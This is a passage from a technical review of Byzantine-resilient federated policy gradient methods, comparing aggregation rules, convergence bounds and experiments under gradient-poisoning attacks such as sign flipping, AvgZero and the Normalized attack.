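In round 100, the new trajectory makes up only 1 per cent of $h_t$. The error in $h_t$ is an average of $t$ bounded terms, each with mean zero given the past, so it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, and the honest agents' vectors move closer together. The server combines all the vectors with one of the six rules and takes a normalised step along the result. The error of the combined vector is at most $\lambda$ times the diameter of the set of honest vectors, plus the error of their average. Both terms shrink towards zero as the rounds continue. In FedPG-BR's theorem, more rounds do not reduce the Byzantine term, which shrinks only if the agents use larger batches.

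This relies on identical environments. If they differ, the honest vectors stay a fixed distance apart, and an error of up to $\lambda$ times that distance can remain.

### The global convergence theorem

The theorem concerns the return itself, not just the gradient. After $T$ rounds, the final policy satisfies

$$J^*-J(\theta_T)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{KT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log T}{T}}\right),$$

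where $J^*$ is the best return of any policy. The guarantee applies to the last policy, whereas Fan and colleagues' theorem covers one picked at random from the run.

The term with $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ does not shrink with training. It measures the error in how the chosen family of policies represents each action's advantage, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour. It is zero for a table with a separate softmax entry for every state and action, and usually small for rich neural networks. But the theorem divides its square root by $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, an $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 10 from a maximum possible return of 100.

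The theorem also assumes that gradient estimates have bounded variance, that $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is bounded and changes smoothly with $\theta$, and that the Fisher information matrix of the policy is bounded away from zero. This last condition means that moving $\theta$ in any direction noticeably changes the action probabilities. It prevents a policy from getting stuck where its gradient is zero but better policies exist.

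Many common policies violate this condition. If a network ends in a softmax over two actions, adding the same number to both output biases doesn't change the probabilities, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction. The tabular softmax policy, for which $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is zero, violates the condition for the same reason. Ganesh and colleagues give Gaussian policies with linear means and clipping as an example that satisfies it, but such simple policies may have a large $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$. Where its assumptions hold, the theorem is stronger than one about stationary points, but it is hard to know whether they hold for a neural network.

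Getting within $\epsilon$ of the limit set by $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ takes

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\epsilon\left(\frac1K+\lambda^2\log K\right)\right)$$

trajectories per agent. The logarithm of $K$ is an advance on earlier analysis. The server's error depends on the largest error among the honest agents, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounded that by adding up all the honest errors, which costs a factor of $K-f$. Because each error in Res-NHARPG is an average of many bounded terms, very large errors are rare, and Ganesh and colleagues could replace this factor with a logarithmic one.

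For the order-optimal rules, with $d$ held fixed, the bracket is roughly $1/K+f^2/K^2$, up to logarithmic factors. If $f$ grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, doubling the number of agents roughly halves the work each one does. The optimality claim relies on a lower bound that Alistarh and colleagues proved for a class of linear problems. Ganesh and colleagues believe that the bound also holds for their problem but do not prove it.

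At the size of the experiments, the bound is much less favourable. Leaving aside the constants hidden in the $O$, the bracket equals 1 for a single honest agent. With MDA and ten agents, three of them Byzantine, it is about 1.8, so the bound does not show that an honest agent gains by joining. With three attackers among 100 agents, it is about 0.03. If attackers remain 30 per cent of the agents, however, $\lambda$ stays at 0.86 and adding agents does not help. With ten agents, the Byzantine part of the bracket is 19 times as large for the median as for MDA, and 28 times as large for mean around median.

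### What the six rules did in experiments

Ganesh and colleagues trained ten agents, three of them Byzantine, on CartPole and on InvertedPendulum, a similar balancing task in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They compared the six rules with two undefended methods that used a simple mean, one with the same variance reduction and one with plain policy gradients. They ran each method with five random seeds.

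On CartPole, all six rules reached the maximum return of 500 within 1,000 trajectories under random noise, random action and sign flipping. On InvertedPendulum, all six beat the simple mean, but only some reached the expert return of 1,000. MDA reached it under every attack. This fits its low $\lambda$, though two tasks and five seeds are too few to rank the rules.

Variance reduction helped the simple mean against the milder attacks, particularly on CartPole. With or without variance reduction, the undefended mean tended to fail under sign flipping and on the harder task. Once an attack is strong enough to reverse the mean, variance reduction only makes the reversed mean more precise.

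According to the appendix, the random-noise agents add noise to their gradients, whereas those of Fan and colleagues sent noise instead of gradients. The appendix doesn't give the size of the noise or the sign-flipping factor, so the failures of the simple mean are hard to compare with those in other papers.

The six rules handled random action worse than the other attacks, although the simple mean with variance reduction handled it better. The rules screen for unusual vectors, but a random-action agent's message has an ordinary length and may lie well within the spread of honest messages. This also limits how far it can shift a mean. An attack can therefore be hard to filter out and still do little harm, which is consistent with *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, where undefended agents were resilient on easy tasks.

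Ganesh and colleagues ran further tests on four more demanding MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Inverted Double Pendulum. These cover only random noise and only MDA. MDA beat both undefended methods on all four. On Inverted Double Pendulum its best score exceeded 9,000, close to the best published results, while the undefended methods stayed below 500. Fed-ADMM, a federated method without a Byzantine defence, also did worse despite using more samples:

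| Task | MDA with Res-NHARPG | Fed-ADMM |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | above 400 | 350 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | above 4,000 | 90 |
| Walker | about 1,000 | below 300 |

The gap on Hopper is small. All the methods in the main comparison shared one set of hyperparameters with little tuning, so the scores are better evidence of how the aggregation rules compare than of what Res-NHARPG can achieve. The tests on these four tasks did not include sign flipping.

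### Robust averages with PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* applies PPO to four connected power networks and compares its own aggregation rule with the simple mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum. The rule combines trimming with weights based on reward and detection quality.

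The paper tests sign flipping, Gaussian noise and scaled-up updates by measuring how far the aggregate moves from a reference update. Its own rule reduced this error by 98.62 per cent compared with the simple mean. But the false updates were extreme. The sign-flipped ones were 29 benign-update lengths from the reference, which would correspond to a factor $c$ of about 28, and the Gaussian ones were 62 lengths away. Almost any robust rule should remove such vectors. A smaller aggregation error also does not by itself show that the agents learned a better policy. The paper's convergence guarantee assumes that fewer than a quarter of the networks are Byzantine, so with four networks it allows no Byzantine ones.

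A separate table compares agents' returns under each rule. On the larger test grid, the simple mean scored 1,083, close to Krum's 1,114 and above the new rule's 980, so this comparison apparently did not include poisoned updates. The trimmed mean scored 1,100 and the median only 929. Yet with four agents and one value trimmed from each end, both rules average the two middle values and should be identical. Either the code defines its median differently, or two runs of the same method can differ by 170 points by chance. A chance difference that large would be nearly as wide as the whole spread between the best and worst rules in the table.

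## Defence without a trusted server

The robust rules described so far run on one server, and none of them helps if that server is faulty. A decentralised federation has no server. Each agent keeps its own copy of the parameters, sends its gradient to all the others and combines the vectors it receives. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* develops DecByzPG for this setting from ByzPG, a simpler method that uses a server.

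Byzantine agents in this model cannot change or delay messages between honest agents. They also cannot alter stored parameters, even their own. This restriction is necessary because the set of Byzantine agents may change every round. Without it, an agent that had just become honest again could start from corrupted parameters and pass them on.

### Different messages to different agents

A server sends every agent the same new policy, even if the update was poor. Without a server, a Byzantine agent can send different vectors to different agents, and a robust aggregation rule alone does not keep the honest agents' policies in agreement.

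Suppose there are ten honest agents and three Byzantine ones. In one coordinate, the honest agents send 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The Byzantine agents send a huge positive number to five of the honest agents and a huge negative number to the other five. Every honest agent takes the median of the 13 values. Those sent the positive number get 0.7 and the others get 0.4. Both results lie well inside the honest range, so the median has worked as intended, but the two groups' parameters are now $0.3\,\eta$ apart, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the attackers repeat this for 100 rounds and the gradients change little, the gap grows to $30\,\eta$.

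The two groups then run different policies and estimate gradients at different points. This spreads out the honest estimates, which makes the attackers' vectors harder to detect. DecByzPG therefore adds a step in which the agents bring their parameters back together.

### ByzPG: a coin flip instead of an inner loop

ByzPG still has a trusted server with its own copy of the environment, as FedPG-BR does. It replaces FedPG-BR's inner loop with a random choice, made afresh in every round:

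- With probability $p$, each agent collects a large batch of $N$ trajectories and sends its gradient estimate. The server combines the estimates with a robust rule.
- Otherwise, only the server collects data, a small batch of $B$ trajectories, and uses it to correct the previous estimate.

The correction is

$$v_t=v_{t-1}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl[g(\tau_i,\theta_t)-\omega_i\,g(\tau_i,\theta_{t-1})\bigr],$$

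where $\omega_i$ is the same kind of probability ratio as in FedPG-BR. The agents take no part in small-batch rounds because, according to the paper's analysis, the bias from filtering their vectors would cost more than the extra data would gain.

ByzPG's robust rule must have an expected squared error of at most a constant times $\alpha$ times the average squared distance between honest vectors. When $\alpha=0$, the rule must therefore return the exact mean, which a median does not. To meet this requirement, the server uses bucketing. It shuffles the received vectors into small groups, averages each group and applies a rule such as the geometric median to the averages. For the geometric median, the group size is $1/(2\alpha)$, rounded down. With three attackers among 13 agents, the groups are pairs with one vector left over, and the attackers can corrupt at most three of the seven averages.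 As $\alpha$ falls, the groups grow until one group contains every vector and the result is the mean. The server needs a value for $\alpha$ to choose the group size.

For the target $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|^2\le\epsilon$, the paper gives the number of trajectories per agent as

$$O\!\left(\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K^{1/2}\epsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{K\epsilon^{3/2}}\right).$$

Without attackers, $K$ agents would then each need only $1/K$ of the data that one agent needs alone. However, the step size in the proof relies on the error in the small-batch correction shrinking as $K$ grows, but the server computes that correction from a fixed number of its own trajectories. With that number fixed, the same argument appears to give a speed-up of only $\sqrt K$. To get the full factor of $K$, the server would need to collect about $K$ trajectories in every small-batch round.

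### A weaker assumption about noise

ByzPG and DecByzPG require only that the variance of the estimates be at most $\sigma^2$, the usual assumption for policy gradient methods without attackers, whereas FedPG-BR requires a hard limit on the error of every estimate. ByzPG and DecByzPG also do not need $\sigma$ as a filter setting.

The improvement is that $\sigma$ can be much smaller. Both papers' assumptions cap the length of an estimate at $HG(R+|b|)/(1-\gamma)$, which also puts a hard limit on the error. For runs of 500 steps with rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.999$ and no baseline, this limit is a million times $G$. A guarantee based on such a large $\sigma$ would be useless, but the standard deviation of the estimates may be thousands of times smaller.

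The new methods keep another assumption that Ganesh and colleagues criticise, a limit on the variance of the weights $\omega$. They also require that variance to shrink with the squared distance between the two policies.

### DecByzPG: aggregate, step, agree

In DecByzPG, every agent does the work of ByzPG's server for itself. One round has five steps:

1. The agents make a common random choice between a large and a small batch.
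2. Each agent runs its own policy and estimates the gradient. In a small-batch round, it corrects the previous estimate as in ByzPG.
3. Each agent sends its estimate to all the others and combines the $K$ vectors with a robust rule.
4. It takes a provisional step along the result.
5. The agents exchange their provisional parameters several times and move them closer together.

In step 2, an agent uses $(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})/\eta$, its last parameter change divided by the step size, as the previous estimate. This change includes the effect of the agreement step, so it is nearly the same for all honest agents, while the gradients they each aggregated for themselves might not be.

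For the common choice in step 1, the paper suggests using, in practice, a pseudorandom generator seeded from the shared initial parameters. A Byzantine agent can compute the same sequence and predict every future choice, including which round's policy the algorithm will return. The theorem averages over all rounds, so it does not cover attackers who concentrate their attack on that round. A Byzantine-resilient protocol for drawing random numbers would avoid the problem, and such protocols exist in theory.

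The agreement step uses averaging agreement. Each agent sends its parameters to everyone, applies minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) to the vectors it receives, keeping at least $(1-\alpha)K$ of them, and replaces its parameters with the result. The agents repeat this $\kappa$ times.

In the example above, five honest agents are at 0.7 and five at 0.4, in units of $\eta$. The attackers now send 0.7 to the first group and 0.4 to the second. An agent in the first group receives eight values of 0.7 and five of 0.4, so any ten values it picks include both. At worst it moves to 0.64, and an agent in the second group moves to 0.46. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, and after ten exchanges less than 1 per cent of the original gap remains.

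The attackers could instead send 0.7 to everyone. All ten honest agents might then move to 0.64 and agree at once, but their average would rise from 0.55 to 0.64. Averaging agreement therefore requires that the distance between honest agents shrink by a factor of $2^\kappa$ and that their average move by no more than a constant times the original distance. In this example, halving the gap takes two exchanges, so the number of exchanges may have to be a small multiple of $\kappa$.

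The agreement step limits DecByzPG to $\alpha<1/4$, compared with $\alpha<1/2$ for ByzPG. In a version that avoids MDA's slow search, each agent keeps the vectors nearest to its own, but this version tolerates only $\alpha<1/5$.

### What the guarantee costs

The theorem for DecByzPG bounds the average squared gradient by three terms. The first shrinks with the number of rounds, and the second is proportional to $\frac{\sigma^2}{N}(\alpha+\frac1K)$, as in ByzPG. The third is of order $2^{-\kappa}$ and comes from the remaining disagreement. The guarantee covers slightly less than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the agents, so it may leave out a few honest ones in a large federation.

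The number of trajectories per agent is

$$O\!\left(\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K\epsilon^2}+\frac{\alpha^{1/2}}{K^{1/2}\epsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{K\epsilon^{3/2}}\right).$$

The first term arises because attackers make up a fixed share of the federation. To reach the target, the batch size $N$ must be of order $\alpha/\epsilon$. The analysis sets $p=1/N$, so an error stays in the estimate for about $N$ rounds before the next large batch replaces it. Because each round can add new errors from aggregation and agreement, the step size must be of order $1/(N\sqrt\alpha)$. The number of rounds is then of order $N\sqrt\alpha/\epsilon$, or $\alpha^{3/2}/\epsilon^2$, and each agent collects only a few trajectories per round on average.

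The table compares the published rates, without constants. PAGE-PG is the single-agent method to which ByzPG and DecByzPG reduce when $K=1$.

| Method | No attackers | Fixed share of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| PAGE-PG, one agent | $\epsilon^{-3/2}$ | not applicable |
| FedPG-BR | $K^{-2/3}\epsilon^{-5/3}$ | $\epsilon^{-5/3}$ |
| ByzPG | $K^{-1}\epsilon^{-3/2}$ | $K^{-1/2}\epsilon^{-3/2}$ |
| DecByzPG | $K^{-1}\epsilon^{-3/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

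When attackers make up a fixed share of the federation, DecByzPG's rate is no better than that of plain policy gradients with one agent. If the target $\epsilon$ is small enough, an honest agent then has a better guarantee from training alone with PAGE-PG than from joining the federation. If the number of attackers is fixed instead, the rate is $K^{-3/2}\epsilon^{-2}+K^{-1}\epsilon^{-3/2}$, and joining gives the better guarantee once $K$ is large enough.

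Decentralisation also adds communication. Thirteen agents send 156 messages each time they all exchange vectors, whereas a server would need 26 to collect 13 gradients and send the policy back to each agent. With ten agreement exchanges, a round of DecByzPG takes 1,716 messages, each as long as the full parameter vector. The required number of exchanges grows only logarithmically with $N$, $K$ and $1/\epsilon$.

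### Three attackers among thirteen

The experiments use CartPole and LunarLander, with ten runs of each setting. Without attackers, DecByzPG learned faster with five agents than with one, and faster still with 13. In the attack tests, three of the 13 agents were Byzantine, the most that the $1/4$ limit allows. This share is above $1/5$, so the guarantee for the faster agreement procedure would not apply.

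The undefended comparison, Dec-PAGE-PG, averages all gradients and has no agreement step. The paper reports the honest agents' average return as learning curves, not as a table of final scores:

- On CartPole, random actions barely affected the undefended agents. Both other attacks, LargeNoise and AvgZero, were highly effective against them.
- On LunarLander, random actions alone were enough to break undefended training.
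- DecByzPG came close to the unattacked Dec-PAGE-PG under all three attacks on both tasks, and always did better than one honest agent with PAGE-PG.

ByzPG gave much the same results in its own tests with a server.

The CartPole result for random actions conflicts with that of Fan and colleagues, who found that the same kind of attack stopped undefended methods from learning CartPole at all. The two papers share an author and use policy networks with the same hidden layers. But the earlier test had 30 per cent attackers instead of 23 per cent, a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.005, and different undefended methods. Neither paper tests which of these differences explains the conflict. Random action is a poor test of a defence on CartPole because undefended agents may also learn despite the attack.

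LargeNoise and AvgZero avoid this by corrupting the message directly. But a robust rule can easily remove the noise in LargeNoise, so that test is better evidence that averaging is weak than that the defence is strong.

### AvgZero is sign flipping with perfect information

In AvgZero, the Byzantine agents choose their vectors so that the average of all the messages is close to zero. For exact cancellation, the Byzantine vectors must add up to minus the sum of the honest ones. If the attackers share the work equally, each sends

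$$-\frac1f\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}g_k=-\frac{K-f}{f}\,\bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient. With ten honest agents and three Byzantine ones, the factor is $-10/3$. This is exactly the reversal threshold for sign flipping, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. AvgZero is therefore a colluding form of sign flipping, or inner product manipulation with $z=10/3$.

Independent sign-flippers with $c=10/3$ would also reduce the expected mean to zero, but because each multiplies its own noisy estimate, the mean of the 13 messages would keep a random error of about $0.51\,s$ per coordinate, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one honest estimate. AvgZero cancels the honest agents' noise along with their gradient. With exact cancellation and plain gradient steps, the undefended policy keeps its initial parameters.

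Unlike ordinary sign-flippers, the AvgZero attackers must know the sum of the honest vectors before they send their own. The Byzantine model allows this, but a real attacker may find it difficult. The paper's experiments use Adam, so even a tiny remainder in the average could matter if it kept the same direction from round to round.

A robust rule can separate the false vectors from the honest ones fairly easily while the true gradient is long, because the false vectors are then 4.3 gradient lengths from the honest average and three identical vectors cannot outvote ten honest ones. Separating them is harder when the gradient is short compared with the honest agents' noise. The experiments include no standard sign-flipping test, but Fan and colleagues' factor of 2.5 would have been weaker here. With three attackers among 13, it leaves an expected mean of $0.19\,g$, which still points in the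 direction of the true gradient.

The tests provide little evidence about the agreement step. None of the three attacks, as the paper describes them, sends different vectors to different agents. If all agents receive the same 13 vectors and apply the same deterministic rule, their parameters stay identical without an agreement step, though random bucketing could make them differ slightly. The comparison with Dec-PAGE-PG also cannot separate the effects of robust aggregation and agreement, because Dec-PAGE-PG lacks both. A better test would compare DecByzPG with and without its agreement step while the attackers split the honest agents as in the median example.

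Using Adam also departs from the theorem, which covers only plain gradient updates. Step 2 of the algorithm recovers the previous gradient estimate by dividing an update by $\eta$, but this doesn't work with Adam because its updates are not proportional to the gradient.

### When agents hear only a few neighbours

DecByzPG assumes that every agent can reach every other. In a sparser network, an agent's safety depends on its own neighbours rather than on the overall share of attackers.

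In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022) study agents that share the parameters of their policies and value estimates with neighbours. An agent using the medoid rule adopts the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. The soft-medoid rule takes a weighted average in which vectors far from the rest get exponentially smaller weights. Both rules limit the effect of false vectors, however large, if healthy agents are a majority of the neighbourhood, counting the agent itself.

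Unlike sign flipping and random noise, their attack steers a chosen neighbour towards a harmful policy by rewriting the parameters that one agent shares. The attacker knows the network and the aggregation rule. On HalfCheetah, the soft-medoid gave the highest average reward under two versions of this attack, one designed against averaging and one against the coordinate-wise median.

Four of the eight agents in the test network have only one neighbour. If that neighbour is Byzantine, the soft-medoid weights the two agents' vectors equally, however extreme the false one is. One sign-flipping or noisy agent could therefore ruin another agent's parameters, even though attackers make up only 12.5 per cent of the network.

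Agents can also check messages by comparing copies that arrive by different routes. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) applies this check to agents that learn a table of action values instead of using a policy gradient. The attacker can corrupt up to $F$ communication links in each exchange, but all the agents are honest. Each agent relays its neighbours' values, and a recipient accepts a value only if at least $3F+1$ identical copies arrive.

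Lee and Panagou prove that all agents learn the optimal values with their method, provided the network has enough overlapping routes. Earlier methods that discard extreme values generally reach only near-optimal values, partly because agent A may discard B's value while B keeps A's, and this one-way flow of information biases the result.

Comparing the gradients that neighbours receive from a Byzantine agent would expose it if it sent them different gradients, but not if it sent everyone the same flipped gradient, because all the copies would match. Policy gradient agents would still need a robust aggregation rule to defend against the second attack.

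The task is harder if each agent has its own private rewards and the team wants to maximise their average. Lee and Panagou cite *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) as showing that agents generally cannot compute the honest agents' average reward exactly when some agents are Byzantine. DecByzPG avoids this by giving all agents identical environments, so each honest gradient estimates the same quantity.

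It also gives each agent a separate copy of the environment, so a Byzantine agent's actions affect only its own data. When agents share one environment, bad actions do damage that no message filter can undo. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) study compromised agents that secretly replace the actions planned for them. They construct two cases with identical public records and show that no learner can tell from those records how well its policy would withstand the worst attack.

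## What passing the two tests shows, and which attacks get further

Experiments on federated policy gradients have similar setups, in which ten to thirty agents learn CartPole and one or two other tasks while a quarter to a third of the agents misbehave. But the details differ so much that two defences can both pass a "random noise" test without having faced the same attack.

| Paper | Agents (Byzantine) | Sign flipping | Random noise | Tasks | Runs | Measure |
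|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 10 (3) | $c=2.5$ | random vector instead, size not given | CartPole, LunarLander, HalfCheetah | 10 | return during training |
| Ganesh and colleagues | 10 (3) | factor not given | noise added, size not given | CartPole, InvertedPendulum (noise also on four others) | 5 | return during training |
| DecByzPG | 13 (3) | none, AvgZero instead | random vector instead, "large" variance | CartPole, LunarLander | 10 | honest agents' average return during training |
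| Fang and colleagues | 30 (9) | none | Gaussian vector instead, standard deviation 32 per coordinate | CartPole, LunarLander, InvertedPendulum | not given | return after training |
| *When to Intervene?* | 30 (10) | none | none | CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander | 3 | fall in return after training |

Only Fan and colleagues give a sign-flipping factor, and only Fang and colleagues give a noise scale, so readers can't compare results from any two of these papers at the same known attack strength.

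The effect of even a published factor depends on the Byzantine share. The factor of 2.5 only just reverses the mean with three attackers in ten, but with ten in 30 it gives an expected mean of $-0.17\,g$.

The papers also use different measures. Zero-mean noise mostly delays learning, which a return recorded only at the end of training can miss. For example, a defence could learn CartPole at half the normal speed and still finish with a perfect return of 500. CartPole is also the only task that all five papers share, and its maximum return hides any difference between defences that reach it.

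Results for the same rule can seem to conflict between papers. On InvertedPendulum, Ganesh and colleagues found that all six of their robust rules, including the trimmed mean, beat simple averaging under the random action attack. Fang and colleagues report that the trimmed mean reached only 152.7 out of 1,000 under that attack, with the same share of Byzantine agents. Both findings may be correct, because Ganesh and colleagues applied the rule to variance-reduced estimates and Fang and colleagues applied it to plain ones, but neither paper tests this explanation.

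Fang and colleagues took random noise and random action from the original three tests but dropped sign flipping, the simplest way of reversing an update, without giving a reason. They added the Trim and Shejwalkar attacks, which come from supervised learning and target robust rules. Their experiments compare six aggregation rules under five attacks.

### What the two tests are good for

Sign flipping needs only an extra multiplication, and random noise needs only a random number generator. Neither attacker has to know the aggregation rule, so a tester can use the same attack on every defence. Both attacks resemble real faults, such as a sign error in the code or a device that returns garbage.

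The two tests complement each other because sign flipping biases the expected update, while zero-mean noise only makes the update less reliable. An aggregation rule can handle one attack better than the other. The median, for example, copes better with large noise than with flipped gradients.

Failing either test is strong evidence against a defence, since the attacker knew nothing about it. Passing is weaker evidence in its favour, especially when the attack was easy to spot. On CartPole, Fang and colleagues' noise vectors are more than 5,000 times as long as FedPG-BR's fallback radius. A filter that removes such vectors could still accept harmful ones just inside its radius.

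### Attacks that try to pass as honest

In an adaptive attack, the attackers choose their vectors using knowledge of the defence or of other agents' gradients. Fan and colleagues tried two such attacks on FedPG-BR in all three of their tasks, with three of the ten agents attacking each time.

In the first, called the FedPG attack, the attackers know exactly how the filter works and collude to send vectors as far from the true gradient as they believe it will accept. FedPG-BR still clearly outperformed a single agent on every task and did only slightly worse than with ten honest agents.

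The attack was probably weaker than it sounds. The attackers estimate $\sigma$ from the distances between their own gradients, each of which is already an average over a batch of trajectories. With CartPole's 16 trajectories per batch, two of these averages typically lie no more than about $0.35\,\sigma$ apart. The attackers would therefore aim for an offset of about $0.5\,\sigma$, less than the tight radius of $1.32\,\sigma$.

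The direction of the attack is also unclear, because the published formula adds a number to a vector. If the code adds that number to every coordinate, the message is about $10\,\sigma$ from the true gradient and the filter discards it. If the code instead adds a vector of the intended length, the formula doesn't specify that the vector points against the gradient. A vector in an unrelated direction would be almost perpendicular to the gradient and would do little to reverse progress.

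In the variance attack, which comes from supervised learning, colluding attackers shift the average by an amount small enough to look like ordinary disagreement between honest agents. Under this attack, FedPG-BR did barely worse than it did with ten honest agents. Fan and colleagues conclude that it defends perfectly against the attack and credit variance reduction for this.

However, the attack was mild at the strength tested. Each attacker moved each coordinate by 0.18 standard deviations of an honest estimate, so three attackers among ten agents moved the mean by 0.054 standard deviations. The random error of that mean is about six times as large. The shift can add up because it repeats every round while the random errors partly cancel, but it reverses a coordinate of the mean only where the true gradient is very small. A simple mean might also have withstood the attack. The published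 comparison includes a single agent and ten honest agents, but no undefended method under the same attack.

When nine of 30 agents are attackers, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.43 instead of 0.18. The shift in the mean then rises to 0.13 standard deviations, while the mean's random error falls to 0.18 standard deviations. A federation of ten agents is therefore an easy test for a defence against this attack, even though the share of attackers is the same.

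### An attack on the direction of the update

Fang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on robust rules had the wrong objective. The Trim attack treats each coordinate separately. The Shejwalkar attack is designed to move the combined vector as far as possible, but this can leave the vector's direction unchanged. Fang and colleagues' Normalized attack is designed to maximise the angle between the update the server computes under attack and the one it would have computed otherwise.

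With nine of 30 agents malicious, this attack cut FedPG-BR's return on CartPole from 500 to 101.4. On LunarLander, it cut the return of median aggregation from 219.3 to −33.3. Random noise did no comparable damage to FedPG-BR. Of the five attacks in the paper, only the Normalized attack substantially harmed FedPG-BR on all three tasks.

The attacker in these experiments knows the aggregation rule and sees every agent's gradient. When it saw only the gradients of its own nine agents, FedPG-BR scored 242.6 on CartPole. Hiding the honest agents' gradients would therefore help, but the policy would still lose more than half its return. The attack also damaged robust rules when it began halfway through training, so vetting agents only at the start would not protect the server.

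FedPG-BR had passed the standard tests on the same task with nearly the same settings. The batch size, network, $\sigma$, $\delta$ and 30 per cent share of attackers all match those of Fan and colleagues. The main difference is the number of agents, 30 instead of ten. The two teams may not have run the same filter, because Fang and colleagues describe it as checking direction and magnitude against a median vector, whereas the original checks only distances.

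The original filter's geometry allows this kind of collapse. With 30 agents, the tight radius on CartPole grows to about $1.52\,\sigma$. If nine attackers send vectors at the edge of that radius, on the side opposite the gradient, they move the average by $0.46\,\sigma$. The table compares the average step along the true gradient in this worst case and under sign flipping, ignoring the honest agents' noise. Negative values point downhill.

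| Length of the true gradient | Sign flipping, $c=2.5$ | Nine vectors at the filter's edge |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | $1.00\,\sigma$ (filter removes the attackers) | $0.54\,\sigma$ |
| $0.4\,\sigma$ | $-0.02\,\sigma$ | $-0.06\,\sigma$ |
| $0.2\,\sigma$ | $-0.01\,\sigma$ | $-0.26\,\sigma$ |

Unlike sign flipping, the worst-case attack keeps its strength as the gradient shrinks. It also slows learning while the gradient is large, when the filter would catch a flipped vector. The random error of the average is at most about a twelfth as large as the shift the attack causes, so noise does not hide the shift. Adam would turn such a steady shift into nearly full-sized steps. Fang and colleagues do not report how close their vectors came to this worst case.

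The fall in return does not contradict FedPG-BR's convergence theorem, because the CartPole runs do not meet its conditions.

The Normalized attack starts from a direction that looks honest and alters it with a chosen perturbation. One of the three perturbations in the paper is the reverse of the average gradient, so that version resembles sign flipping with added tuning. The default perturbation uses only the sign of each coordinate, and FedPG-BR was particularly vulnerable to it. The missing sign-flipping test matters most here, because testing plain sign flipping with 30 agents would have shown how much of the damage came from the tuning.

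The paper averages each score over ten test runs of a trained policy but doesn't report how many times the agents trained from scratch, so the reader can't tell how much the score of 101.4 would vary between training runs. The attacker must also know the server's aggregation rule, which Fang and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Training several policies and taking a vote

Their defence trains several policies because an attack may ruin one. The server divides the agents into separate groups by hashing their IDs, which means using a fixed formula to turn each ID into a group number. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. Every policy then proposes an action, and the system chooses by majority vote. If actions are continuous, such as a motor force, the system takes the geometric median of the proposals instead.

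With five groups, FedPG-BR scored 500 on CartPole under the Normalized attack, up from 101.4 with a single policy. On InvertedPendulum under the random-action attack, the trimmed mean's score rose from 152.7 to 1,000. The robust rules kept working inside the ensemble with up to 40 per cent malicious agents, with three, five or seven groups, and with up to 90 agents. Simple averaging remained vulnerable even inside the ensemble, so voting did not remove the need for robust aggregation.

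The proof covers much less than this. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes that the most popular and second most popular actions would receive without an attack. The winning action in a given state cannot change if the number of malicious agents satisfies

$$f\;\le\;\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours the second action and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is simple. One malicious agent can spoil at most one group, and a spoiled group can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

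With five groups that all agree, the guarantee covers two malicious agents. It covers one if the vote is four to one, and none if it is three to two. The success against nine malicious agents is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain. Covering nine would take 19 groups in full agreement, and with 30 agents most of those groups would have only one or two members. In the test with 90 agents and nine groups, the guarantee covered at most four malicious agents, but 27 were present.

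The theorem is conservative because it assumes that a single malicious agent corrupts its whole group, whatever rule the group uses. In practice, a robust rule can often protect a group with an honest majority. Suppose the hashing works like a random draw and produces five groups of six. With nine malicious agents, at least three groups keep an honest majority in more than 99 per cent of draws. With 12, the 40 per cent case, fewer than three do in about a third of draws. The ensemble's success at that share may therefore depend partly on how the hashing happened to distribute the malicious agents. An attacker that can choose its agents' IDs could also choose their groups.

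The guarantee is looser for continuous actions. With five groups and two malicious agents, the chosen action can move by up to six times the largest distance between a group's original proposal and the original combined action. The theorem limits this change only within a single state. Because a small change in one action can lead to different later states, the bound does not directly limit the loss in return.

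Grouping also leaves each policy with only a fifth of the agents to learn from, which makes its gradient estimates about $\sqrt5$ times as noisy. These tests can't show the effect of that noise well because CartPole and InvertedPendulum both have a maximum score, and an ensemble that reaches it more slowly gets the same final result. The agents must also store five policies and run all of them to choose each action.

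### Choosing when to interfere

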